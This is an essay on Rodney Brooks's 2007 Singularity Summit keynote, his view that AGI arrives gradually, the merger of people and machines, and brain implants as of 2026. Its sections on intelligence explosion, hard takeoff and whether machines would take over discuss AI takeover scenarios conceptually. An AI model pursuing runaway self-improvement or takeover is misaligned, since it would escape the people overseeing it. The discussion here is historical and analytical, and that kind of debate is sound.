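# Rodney Brooks at the 2007 Singularity Summit: a gradual merger, not a sudden Singularity

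## The 2007 Summit and what Brooks said there

The roboticist Rodney Brooks opened the second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco on 8 September 2007, with a keynote titled "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". The Singularity is the use of technology to create intelligence greater than human, and people often picture it as a sudden break in history. Brooks agreed that machines with general intelligence would come, but he expected them to arrive gradually, in a world already changed by other technologies, among people who carry some of that technology in their bodies.

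Brooks, an Australian, was 52 at the time and held the Panasonic chair of robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory from 1997 to 2007, according to the note printed with his *Not Enough Robots* (2013). With two former students, Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, he had also founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, a robot that soldiers used against roadside bombs. He spent a good part of his half hour at the Summit talking about robots.

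### The Summit and its subject

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Palo Alto non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), organised the Summit. The first Summit took place at Stanford University in 2006. Emerson (2007), the Institute's executive director, announced the second in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. It would have 17 speakers over two days at the Palace of Fine Arts, at $50 a ticket, on the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, opened the event. Bailey (2007), reporting for *Reason* magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, counted about 1,000, including more than 40 media outlets.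 He was a speaker and sat on the Institute's advisory board, so Bailey's lower figure is probably safer.

Some speakers expected smarter-than-human machines very soon. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had popularised the idea, joined by video link and told the audience that AIs would exist before 2030. Bailey reported that Peter Voss, who ran the start-up Adaptive A.I., thought it would almost certainly take less than ten years and quite likely less than five. No surviving account records Brooks naming a year for such machines.

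Brooks began by saying that he had not been involved with the Institute before and so had checked what it meant by "the Singularity". He read out its definition, which the science-fiction blogger goatchurch (2007) transcribed in *The Panasonic Professor* as "The technological creation of a smarter than human intelligence." That wording doesn't specify how quickly this would happen. However, the Institute called the Singularity an "event" in a longer description, which the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) appears to reproduce. The Institute took the name from the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models break down, because models of the future also break down once it contains minds smarter than ours. The same description listed three ways to create such minds: enhancing the human brain, linking brains directly to computers, and building artificial intelligence.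 Brooks's title therefore contradicted the Institute on the word "event", but his expectation that people would take in machine parts was already on the Institute's list.

The machines under discussion were examples of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has the breadth of human intelligence and not just skill at one task. In *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Corwin (2007), who attended the Saturday session, distinguished the two kinds of AI by their ability to learn. Robots like the Roomba run on "narrow" AI and cannot pick up new skills, whereas a general AI presumably would.

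Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Institute, spoke right after Brooks and sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools. In a text that MIRI (2007) published the same month, he gave each school a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The accelerating change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because it feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

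The event horizon school goes back to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who coined the term. On this view, minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong version holds that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level.

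The intelligence explosion school traces back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in a 1965 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Yudkowsky's core claim is that this loop exists. His strong claim is that it works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until it produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones.

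Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For instance, someone who extends today's curve for computing power to 2099 assumes that what happens after the Singularity can be predicted, and that progress will not jump to machine speed once machines do the inventing.

Brooks had already spoken and was not responding to this scheme, but it helps to place his view. "Not an event" contradicts the strong claim of the intelligence explosion and fits poorly with a horizon that history crosses at one moment. It is largely compatible with accelerating change, and Brooks used exponential curves himself. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, took a similar view at the same Summit, saying that "the Singularity is a period, not a point", according to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007). Norvig had in mind improvements of one or two per cent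 at a time, with no "big bang".

### The talk

Brooks began speaking at 9.50 in the morning and took questions from 10.20, according to *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007). After the definition, he discussed how hard it is to predict the future, and asked what Parisians watching the first hot-air balloon in 1783 could have foreseen about the age of flight. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke as saying that people overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, wrote that Brooks returned to Clarke several times, and thought the remark was also Brooks's view of the Singularity.

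Brooks then criticized Hollywood, which in his view takes the world exactly as it is and adds one new thing. But by the time AGI appeared, he said, the world would be a very different place, and "we will be long gone, but in a positive way". He then pointed to his own choice of word: "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'." This remark shows that he did not doubt AGI was possible, despite what the title might suggest. The live blogger noted that Brooks does believe AGI is coming, and goatchurch, who doubts it, wrote of "his 'when', my 'if'".

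Brooks then argued that "the future needs AI and robotics" whatever happens with the Singularity, because populations are ageing. Lamis reports that he expected large amounts of venture capital and government money to go into robots that could make up for the shortage of workers in old, wealthy societies. Brooks explained his reasoning more fully the following May in MIT's *Hope on the horizon*. He argued that as the baby boomers grow old, Europe, North America, East Asia and Australia will need far more output from every kind of manual work. At the summit, he supported his optimism with exponential trends in iPod storage and in the distance driverless vehicles could cover.

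Brooks then turned to iRobot's products. The company had sold more than 2.5 million home robots, and about 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 military robots in Afghanistan and Iraq were PackBots. Brooks said the military had deployed none in 2001. He showed pictures of a wrecked PackBot that its handler had named Scooby Doo. It had helped disarm more than 15 roadside bombs. He also mentioned, to Corwin's amusement, websites devoted to clothes for Roombas.

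Brooks, of MIT, recounted some 25 years of robotics. goatchurch was pleased to hear him say that no one in the field had solved human vision. Brooks showed a film of people in the laboratory with Kismet, a robot head with a movable, cartoonish face, and explained how it directs its visual attention and how its designers arranged its emotional states in a three-dimensional space. He also showed Domo, Aaron Edsinger's thesis project, which was built around a sense of physical force. Brooks thought that robots need to respond to people in ways people find comfortable and can read. Corwin objected that this meant building robots for neurotypical users, with typical greetings and facial expressions at the typical moments. She hoped that a really intelligent robot would adapt to whoever lived with it.

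Brooks closed with several scenarios for how AGI might come about. He dismissed the idea that it might emerge by accident, comparing this to accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. He also qualified his "when" by suggesting that human beings may not be smart enough to build an AGI. He ended with a world in which many people have neural implants, devices connected directly to nerves or brain tissue, and in which, he said, "we and our world won't be us anymore".

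### Questions from the floor

Brooks also took questions unrelated to the Singularity. One person asked why iRobot's shares had fallen when the company announced more spending on research. Brooks would not discuss the details, but complained that American companies "get beaten down for putting money into R&D". Asked whether people grow attached to their robots, he said that this happens in homes but is not a factor in the military. The soldier who named his PackBot Scooby Doo may be an exception. Lamis quotes Brooks as saying that owners project onto these machines something "they don't really deserve from a rational point of view", but that "we are not rational human beings".

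The exchange about weapons drew the most comment. Brooks denied reports that PackBots carried machine guns. He said the armed robot was the Talon, made by a rival company, Foster-Miller, and that it had a safety circuit and a human in the loop. He then brought up robots that choose their own targets, unprompted as far as the accounts show. He said the time to act was now, with several ethics conferences due in the coming year, and that the subject belonged in the Geneva Conventions, which he added "some governments" go along with.

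An audience member responded to the aside by saying that the government Brooks had worked for was apparently not one of those. The questioner asked whether it was a good idea to develop AI in robots for the United States, which could lead to "some of the worst nightmare scenarios". Brooks replied that this was "in a sense nothing to do with AI". He said scientists had faced the question since Leonardo da Vinci, who he said lived entirely off military work for his patrons. He considered scientists responsible for worrying about controls and about how people use their inventions. He thought the Geneva Conventions had worked well and credited them with the scarcity of biological weapons. He added that governments change and that people can change them. He expected the question to be around for a long time, but said, "I don't think it's AI specific".

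Goatchurch called this backpedalling, and an example of how hard it is to make a man understand something when his income depends on not understanding it. He asked how roaming armed robots differ from a minefield, and had little faith that private contractors' software would make the difference. He illustrated the post with the Goliath, a remote-controlled tracked mine of 1942 that carried up to 100 kilograms of explosive. Lamis, a far friendlier witness, also wrote that Brooks "deflected" the question.

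They have a case. A minute earlier, Brooks had said that independent targeting needs new law, an issue that exists only because of AI, and he never connected this to his answer. His answer was fair enough on whether a scientist should take military money, which is an old problem. The motive Goatchurch attributes to him is a guess, and it doesn't fit well with the fact that Brooks had robots to sell the army and had just asked for limits on them.

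### The surviving accounts

The Institute put recordings of the talks online. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index that volunteers used when transcribing the Summit videos, lists Brooks's talk. A search in late 2026 found no working copy of the recording and no full transcript, so his exact words come from accounts by people who heard the talk.

Goatchurch gives the longest passages. He posted them on 12 November, two months after the event, and their length suggests that he worked from the recording. He chose them to attack Brooks on weapons and to recruit him for Mundane SF, a movement for science fiction about plausible futures, but the live blog reports the military exchange in nearly the same terms. The write-ups by Lamis, from the day itself, and Corwin, from 21 September, cover the whole talk. Corwin's needs some care because she describes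 accelerating change as a belief that the future is "linear", while Yudkowsky's text attributes linear expectations to ordinary intuition and calls them wrong. An Associated Press report on Fox News quotes Brooks briefly twice, and one quotation matches Corwin's version of his closing line almost word for word. *Robots Are Going To Take Over the World* (2007), a blog post by someone in the audience, adds only that Brooks was funny and that he credited military funding with the recent growth in research.

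The accounts disagree on several details. Lamis says a robot cart travelled 20 metres in six hours in 1978, while *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* gives 2 metres and 1979. Lamis's figures are more plausible, because going from 20 metres to the 200 kilometres a driverless car covered in 2005 takes a little over 13 doublings in 27 years, which matches the doubling every two years that he also reports. Lamis also reports a prediction that by 2020 an iPod would hold every film ever made, while the live blog says it would hold every film "worth watching" by 2016. Brooks may well have said both.

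The accounts of the chipmunk comparison are harder to reconcile. Corwin describes a doom scenario in which an AI regards people as people regard chipmunks, and separately reports the suggestion that humans are not smart enough to build AGI. The live blogger reports a single joke, in which someone at the star Tau Ceti laughs at humanity for being, like chipmunks, not smart enough to get there.

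## Why Brooks expected a period and not an event

Brooks mostly outlined his argument at the Summit. He filled it in nine months later, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted its June issue to the Singularity. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) denied that powerful AI would spring from a sudden technological "big bang" and wrote that it was already evolving alongside us. His reasoning starts from a common mistake in forecasting, adding one invention to a world that otherwise stays the same. He then argues that AGI will take many generations of machines, which people will build for ordinary economic reasons, and that nobody will create it by accident. It follows that the world will have changed a great deal before AGI arrives.

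### One invention in an unchanged world

Brooks's example at the Summit was the balloon of 1783. By Corwin's account, Brooks thought the Parisians could not have foreseen problems such as aircraft noise and crowded skies. Those problems came with engines, airports and cheap tickets, and no one could have predicted them from a balloon. Brooks thought people who imagine AGI arriving in today's world are guessing as the Parisians would have been.

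He blamed Hollywood for the habit, and ten years later he gave examples (Brooks, 2017). In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call an android who is almost indistinguishable from a human. The film-makers imagined something close to an AGI but left the rest of the world unchanged. Brooks made the same complaint about researchers who fear a malevolent superintelligence. He wrote that somewhat less intelligent belligerent machines would come long before it, "the really grumpy machines" before those, and merely annoying ones earlier still. By then, people would have had plenty of practice with such machines and would have adjusted both the machines and their surroundings.

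This is good advice, but it shows only that if AGI is a long way off, it will arrive in an unfamiliar world. Brooks needed a separate reason to think that AGI would take a long time. The balloon example could support either a sudden or a gradual arrival, since Parisians saw human flight begin within a few months and only the consequences took generations.

### Many generations and no accidents

He gave that reason in his 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity*. He wrote that people are machines made of biomolecules that interact according to physics and chemistry, so engineers could in principle reproduce human intelligence in silicon and steel. They would start from the "mildly intelligent systems" of the day and improve them generation by generation, under the usual economic and social pressures. iRobot's business worked this way. Customers bought robots to clean floors or inspect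 bombs more safely, and those sales funded the next model.

Brooks did not expect this progress to be smooth. In the essay he also calls for "fundamental breakthroughs", and he thought a machine able to pass his four tests for AGI might take ten years or a hundred. In 2017 he said that the success of deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, had taken thirty years and that nobody had foreseen it. He called it "an isolated event" and acknowledged that there could be others. His "period" can therefore include sudden jumps, as long as no single one takes machines from ordinary software to superhuman intelligence.

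The economic part of this argument looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2008. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's trillion-dollar building programme as a bet on AI that makes better AI. He conceded that present revenue can't justify the spending. Investors are paying partly for a jump they hope will come, whereas Brooks expected each generation of machines to pay for itself.

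Brooks used the comparison with a 747 to argue against another route to a sudden Singularity, in which an AGI emerges unplanned from some large computer system. A jumbo jet has a huge number of parts that must fit together, so nobody builds one in the back yard by accident. Brooks thought the same was true of a mind. Natural selection did produce minds without anyone intending it, but it took hundreds of millions of years, so it gives little reason to expect a sudden event.

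Brooks was less dismissive in the essay. He wrote that some kind of AGI might already exist, unnoticed, on Google's servers, probably the largest computer network on Earth. At the Summit he had asked Google's Peter Norvig whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not. It is hard to tell how serious Brooks was. The suggestion seems to conflict with his 747 analogy, though an AGI that nobody noticed would still fit his view that the Singularity would not be a single event.

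### The iPod and the robot cart

Brooks also showed his audience two exponential trends. The simpler one was the storage that $400 buys in an iPod:

storage = 10 GB × 2^(year − 2003)

He had proposed this in *The Other Exponentials*, a 2004 column in MIT Technology Review, when he had two data points, 10 GB in 2003 and 20 GB in 2004. By the time of the Summit, the curve had held for three more years. In *Technology and Other Trends*, a set of slides from March 2008, Brooks worked out what would follow if it continued. The text of the 20 million books in the Library of Congress comes to about 10,000 GB, so it would fit on an iPod in 2013. The 2020 model would hold 819,200 films, about twice as many as the film database IMDb then listed, and the ones "worth caring about" would fit before 2016. The slides include both film forecasts that witnesses reported from the Summit, so he probably did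 make both.

| Year | Brooks's formula | What Apple sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 GB | 10 GB at $400 |
| 2005 | 40 GB | 30 GB at $349, 60 GB at $449 |
| 2007 | 160 GB | 160 GB at $349 |
| 2013 | 10,240 GB (about 10 TB) | 160 GB |
| 2017 | 163,840 GB (about 160 TB) | 128 GB |
| 2020 | 1,310,720 GB (about 1,300 TB) | 256 GB at $399 |

The trend stopped almost as soon as Brooks had presented it. Apple never sold an iPod with a larger hard drive than the 2007 model's. The formula's prediction was too high by a factor of 64 in 2013 and, based on TechSpot's price of $399 for a 256 GB iPod touch, by a factor of about 5,000 in 2020. Brooks admitted in 2017 that the trend had stopped, and explained that once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's music, customers stopped asking for more. His 2004 column had already remarked that an iPod could hold the average listener's whole collection, but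 he assumed that collections would grow.

That failure matters to his wider argument because he expected demand to drive progress towards AGI. The iPod shows that demand can also stop a trend while the technology still has room to improve. The example counts against using such curves to date the Singularity, and Brooks later used it to make that argument.

His other trend was the distance self-driving vehicles covered in six hours, which doubled about every two years between the Stanford cart of the late 1970s and Stanley, the Stanford car that finished a desert race in 2005. Brooks's slides confirm the 20 metres that Lamis reported for the cart, but date it to 1979, which hardly changes the rate. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* gives 2 metres for the cart, in which case the distance would have doubled every 19 months.

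Two points can't establish that growth was exponential, since many different curves pass through both. In his 2017 essay, Brooks mentioned a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich that drove 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987. On the two-year doubling trend, a vehicle of that year should have covered about 320 metres in six hours. The comparison isn't fair, because a motorway is far easier than a desert track, but the trend has the same problem, since how steady progress looks depends on which machines and tasks are included.

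### Steady doubling and runaway growth

Still, if machine intelligence did improve exponentially, like Brooks's iPods, that would be evidence against a sudden Singularity. An exponential curve has no real bend, although people often picture it as nearly flat until it shoots upwards. Where the bend appears depends on the scale of the graph, and someone living at any point on the curve sees slow progress behind and rapid progress ahead.

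Brooks's 2008 slides define an exponential as a process in which the rate of change of "stuff" is proportional to the amount of stuff already there. If x is the amount and k a constant, then

dx/dt = kx

and x doubles every (ln 2)/k years, however large it has become. The tenth doubling takes as long as the first.

A Singularity that happens at a particular moment needs stronger feedback. The standard illustration, which is not Brooks's, makes growth proportional to the square of x:

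dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

where x₀ is the starting amount. Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. After three years and nine months x has grown 16-fold, compared with less than four-fold under steady two-year doubling, and all the remaining doublings fall within the next three months. At four years the formula gives infinity. No real machine could follow it that far, but well before then growth would be too fast for anyone to keep up with.

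The fact that machines help to build better machines doesn't show that a sudden Singularity will happen, because steady doubling also feeds on itself. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if each improvement speeds up the next by enough to shorten the doubling time. If good ideas become harder to find, growth could even fall below exponential. Brooks raised a similar question in his slides, asking whether having computers of a given power makes it easier to build more powerful ones. He noted that this was not yet happening in 1965, when Gordon Moore first described the growth of computer chips that became known as Moore's law. That growth evidently began without this kind of feedback.

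### Could the last step still be fast?

Brooks's argument does not rule out a sudden intelligence explosion after a long period of gradual change. I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an explosion to begin only once a machine became good enough at designing machines, and decades of gradual progress could come first. An explosion could therefore still happen in a world already full of home robots and neural implants.

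Yudkowsky's own talk gave a reason to doubt that hardware trends would provide much warning. According to the live blog, he cited a claim by Geordie Rose, of the quantum computing company D-Wave, that a 1977 computer running a 2007 algorithm beats a 2007 computer running a 1977 algorithm. Yudkowsky thought a billion operations per second, which an ordinary desktop computer could then manage, might be enough for an intelligence explosion. But he added that people would need another hundred years' worth of science to write the program. If he was right, they had the hardware but lacked the knowledge, and nobody can plot the growth of that knowledge on a chart. Corwin, who heard both men, made the related point that software is very powerful for the physical resources it uses. She thought it short-sighted to dismiss an explosion because there were no obvious signs of one.

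Vernor Vinge had already named the two possibilities in September 2005, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He called a transition that takes years a "soft takeoff" and said that people might disagree about when it began and ended. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. Brooks's period is a soft takeoff, and by Vinge's classification, the future in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* is one too. Brooks and Kurzweil were therefore closer on this point than Brooks's title suggests. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff and compared the hard kind to a natural disaster.

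Vinge nevertheless thought a hard takeoff quite possible, and argued for it in the same magazine issue as Brooks. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes the passage, in which researchers try variations on a theory until one experiment works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". In a similar passage from his 1993 essay on the Singularity, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Robots can ape us but will they ever get real*, the triggering event surprises even the researchers, who thought they were "just tweaking some parameters".

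This is a fair answer to Brooks's 747 comparison. Brooks had ruled out building an AGI by accident, whereas Vinge's researchers are trying hard to build one and don't know which attempt will work. Vinge's evidence for the speed is weaker. He pointed to Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and to the rise of humans, who changed the world far faster than other animals did. But Slammer copied a finished program onto existing computers, which required no invention, and the rise of humans, though quick by the standards of evolution, took many thousands of years. Vinge (2010) later thought that the best precedent might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He expected comparable change within decades, which is much closer to the period Brooks expected.

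Vinge also discussed Brooks's suggestion that the Singularity might happen without our noticing. He considered this most likely if humanity, together with its networks and databases, gradually came to count as a superhuman being, because people could then argue about whether anything had happened. He expected no such ambiguity for computers on their own, and answered "Yes, but only briefly" when asked whether they would ever be as smart as humans.

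Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and was then building software modelled on the brain's cortex, took a position between the two in the same issue. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, and thought this might happen quickly. But he ruled out runaway growth, because exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time at an exponential rate. If Hawkins is right, the arrival of such machines could be an event even though no runaway growth follows.

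The sceptic Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for the idea of smart contracts, agreed with Brooks that there would be no single moment, but asked why anyone should call a period a singularity. In his view, each machine skill, from arithmetic to typesetting, has had its own burst of exponential growth, and all such growth eventually levels off. This is a reasonable complaint about the word. Vinge's 2005 talk contains a partial defence, since a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, and nothing there has to become infinite. Brooks had less need to defend the word because he had taken it from his hosts, whose definition mentions only smarter-than-human intelligence, and his argument would work just as well without it.

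### The evidence from 2026

Brooks and Vinge were arguing about machines that did not exist. Several companies are now trying to start the feedback loop on purpose, by building AI that improves AI. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on this at OpenAI. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose, and another company, Discovery Loop, plans to apply its automated research system to its own designs first. The 747 comparison is less relevant to these projects because they are deliberate, though they don't show that the loop will run away.

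It is harder to tell whether progress is already speeding up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that models are improving at an accelerating rate, though it treats AI that can fully build its own successors as still to come. It points to the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete on their own, which has been doubling. Brooks's iPod example already involved doubling at regular intervals, so only progressively shorter intervals would count against him.

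Many people who accept rapid progress inside laboratories still expect the effects outside to be slow. *What will be left for us to work on?*, by the leader of a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents, takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Axios likewise points out that companies would have to redesign how they work and governments would have to develop expertise. Brooks agrees, and in 2017 he noted that new factories still ran on a kind of controller introduced in 1968. In 2026 he wrote that a technology needs decades of deployment, essentially a human lifetime, to reshape the world's economy.

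Slow deployment supports Brooks's view by making a sudden transformation of daily life less likely. But it also weakens his expectation that the world would change greatly before AGI appeared, because that requires the changes to spread faster than the research advances. If laboratories reach AGI within a few years while factories, hospitals and offices take fifty years to adapt, AGI will arrive in a world otherwise much like the present one, which is the Hollywood plot he told his audience to distrust.

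## The merger of people and machines

Brooks thought that people too would change before AGI arrived, which is what he meant when he told the Summit that "we and our world won't be us anymore". According to goatchurch, some of his closing scenarios started from home robots that look after people, and others from brain implants developed from the cochlear implant. That device, already in use in 2007, lets deaf people hear by converting sound into electrical signals that stimulate the auditory nerve. Brooks thought there might be no "us" and "them" at the turning point, so people might not notice it. Fox News quotes him as saying that "who is us and who is them" would become "a different sort of question".

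The AI that regards people as chipmunks was a less comforting prospect, and Corwin supposed the best we could hope for was that it would find us cute. An earlier interview partly supports the live blogger's version, in which the chipmunks were a joke about human intelligence. In Salon's *Flesh, robots and God*, from February 2002, Brooks said that nobody thinks a raccoon could build a robot raccoon, and that people might likewise be unable to build a robot human. He may well have used the chipmunks to make both points, about how an AI might see people and about the limits of human intelligence. The merger offers a reply to the version Corwin heard, because people could adopt whatever technology went into the machines, which chipmunks can't do with ours.

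### Where the idea came from

Brooks had been saying this since at least 2000, when the website Edge asked a group of thinkers for the most important unreported story of the day. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) wrote that reporters always wanted to know whether clever robots would decide people were useless and take over. He had recently concluded that this would never happen, because there would be no purely human "us" for pure robots to take over from.

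As evidence that people were merging with machines, Brooks cited the thousands of people with cochlear implants and early trials of retina chips, which had given some blind people simple perceptions. He also described meeting a researcher at MIT, a double amputee, who had robotic legs from the knees down with exposed batteries and wiring. Brooks worried that he was falling behind by wearing heavy glasses while everyone else went to the mall for laser eye surgery. He expected decades of moral argument and thought some cultures would accept the changes sooner than others.

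Brooks then wrote that schools might fairly soon have to stop children from switching on neural internet connections during the SAT, the American college entrance test. Not long afterwards, a child might need such an implant to have a chance in an internet version of the exam. In a few sentences, Brooks had moved from devices he had encountered, such as cochlear implants that restore a missing sense, to one that would give a healthy teenager a new ability.

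His book *Flesh and Machines* (2002) made the case at length. According to Quional in *Book Review*, it ends with the message that "the distinction between us and robots is going to disappear". The merger it describes includes biotechnology as well as electronics. *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, a Stanford page named after one of Brooks's papers, reproduces a passage in which people become able to redesign their own bodies as engineers redesign machines. Brooks wrote there that we need not worry about robots because "we will be taking over from ourselves". Fred Bortz, who writes science books for young readers, almost believed the book's account of implants that would give ordinary people extraordinary senses and even telepathy over the internet.

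Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was more critical. In his review, *Now monkeys control robots* (Times Higher Education, 2002), he accepted that part-human, part-machine cyborgs are coming, but called Brooks "a mere reporter" on the subject. Brooks had described monkeys whose brain signals moved a robot arm at MIT, but had barely mentioned work at Emory University in which a person's brain signals operated a computer mouse. The criticism is fair, because Brooks built robots but knew about implants mostly from reading and visits.

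In the 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, Brooks added that robots would become more biological as people took in machine parts. Robots would have components made of artificial organic material, and people and robots might eventually share some parts. Two years later, in *The Robot Invasion Is Coming*, Brooks (2010) predicted a market among baby boomers, who would want to replace body parts as they wore out. He also predicted that an "Augmented Olympics" would succeed the Paralympics. At the Summit, he had used the same ageing population to argue for home robots.

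### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil also predicted a merger, and he started from much the same devices. In *We Are Becoming Cyborgs*, Kurzweil (2002) listed artificial hips, knees, heart valves and fingers, and said the age of neural implants was well under way. He predicted that people would soon routinely put computers into their bodies and brains, and would ultimately be "more nonbiological than biological".

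In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, though Fox News reported 2029 as his date for the Singularity. He expected the machine part of a person's mind to grow exponentially until it far exceeded the biological part, and thought people could eventually live on as software. Brooks gave no date for his merger and was skeptical that people would live on as software. He told Salon that a person's consciousness may be so tied up with their own brain that nobody will manage to copy it into a machine in the next three or four hundred years. *Review of Flesh and Machines* (Kurzweil, 2002) shows that the two men also disagreed about where the software of intelligence would come from.

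For Kurzweil, merging with machines is how the Singularity happens. Brooks expected the merger to come first and happen bit by bit, as patients sought devices to help them hear or walk again and customers then bought other useful ones. But the definition of the Singularity he read out at the Summit covers any smarter-than-human intelligence created by technology, which would include a person made much cleverer by an implant. If Brooks's merger extended from hearing and walking to thinking, it would become a gradual version of Kurzweil's, without a predicted date.

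### Why there would be no takeover

Brooks used the merger to argue that people need not fear their machines. Spelled out, the argument in the 2008 essay runs like this:

1. People will adopt, in their own heads and bodies, the technologies that go into robots.
2. They will do so at least as fast as the robots improve.
3. People will therefore stay a step ahead of machines that have no human part.
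4. So no separate, weaker "us" will remain for the machines to conquer.

Brooks's argument depends on a premise about speed that he does not state. Without it, people could adopt every new part and still fall further behind machines.

Brooks has been right about the adoption of cochlear implants. He counted thousands of users in 2000 and tens of thousands in 2002. By 2026 the implants had restored hearing for over a million people, according to QEPrize (2026), which honoured four of their developers. Broad Institute's *2026 Merkin Prize in Biomedical Technology* (2026) also puts the number of recipients above a million. Many people will evidently accept electronics connected directly to their nerves when the benefit is large enough.

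The merger has been slow, though. Ciminello (2025) found that Italian hospitals carried out 537 cochlear implant procedures in 2001 and 1,595 in 2023, a doubling about every 14 years. In Australia, surgeons implanted 25,611 devices over 23 years, according to *Cochlear implantation in Australia*. A million users worldwide is about one person in 8,000.

A bigger difficulty is that "the technologies that go into robots" include both physical parts, such as sensors and limbs, and intelligence. People have begun to adopt the physical parts, but an AGI would be dangerous because of its intelligence, and neither a cochlear implant nor a robotic leg helps anyone outthink it. To stay ahead, people would need implants that improve thought.

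### Neural implants in 2026

The devices closest to that are brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity and translate it into commands for a machine. They are still rare. *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* (Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal) reviewed the trials from 1998 to 2023 and found 67 participants in 21 research groups. In June 2026 the researcher Mariska Vansteensel put the number of people with such implants at around 150, according to *Brain-computer interface trials are taking off* (Hamzelou, 2026).

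China was the first country to let a company sell an implanted brain-computer interface. In March 2026 its regulator cleared NEO, made by Neuracle of Shanghai, and its health insurance authority gave the device a billing code within 48 hours, according to Platt (2026), *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*. NEO is a coin-sized implant that rests on the brain's outer membrane and controls a soft robotic glove, so that someone who has lost the use of a hand can grip. The journalist Emily Mullin told Science Friday that about three dozen people had tested it. The approval covers only people with spinal cord injuries who still have some movement in the upper arm, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*.

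The United States has not approved any of these implants for sale. Elon Musk's company Neuralink, whose implant has electrode threads that reach into the brain, has had more than 30 participants. In November 2026 the Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial for people with the nerve disease ALS. A pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink's device gives people another way to use a computer. It does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. According to The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*, a team at the University of California, Davis, decodes the brain signals of Casey Harrell, who has ALS, into the sounds of words, and a synthetic copy of his old voice then speaks them.

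None of these devices enhances a healthy person. Scientific American reports that Musk has talked of offering implants to people with no health problems, but describes that as farther off. The nearest thing to an enhancement is cursor speed. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) reports that Neuralink's system can now move a cursor faster than healthy people do. That is a remarkable result for someone who is paralysed. For anyone else, the only gain would be faster cursor control, and it would require brain surgery, with a risk of infection and of scar tissue that weakens the signal.

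Noland Arbaugh, who in 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, had far more to gain from one than a healthy person would. He is paralysed from the neck down and had worked his computer with a stick in his mouth. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, but that the prospect of doing ordinary things again won him over first. Healthy people already have the internet on their phones. As Brooks foresaw, schools have to keep the internet out of exams, but they can collect the phones at the door.

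### Keeping a step ahead

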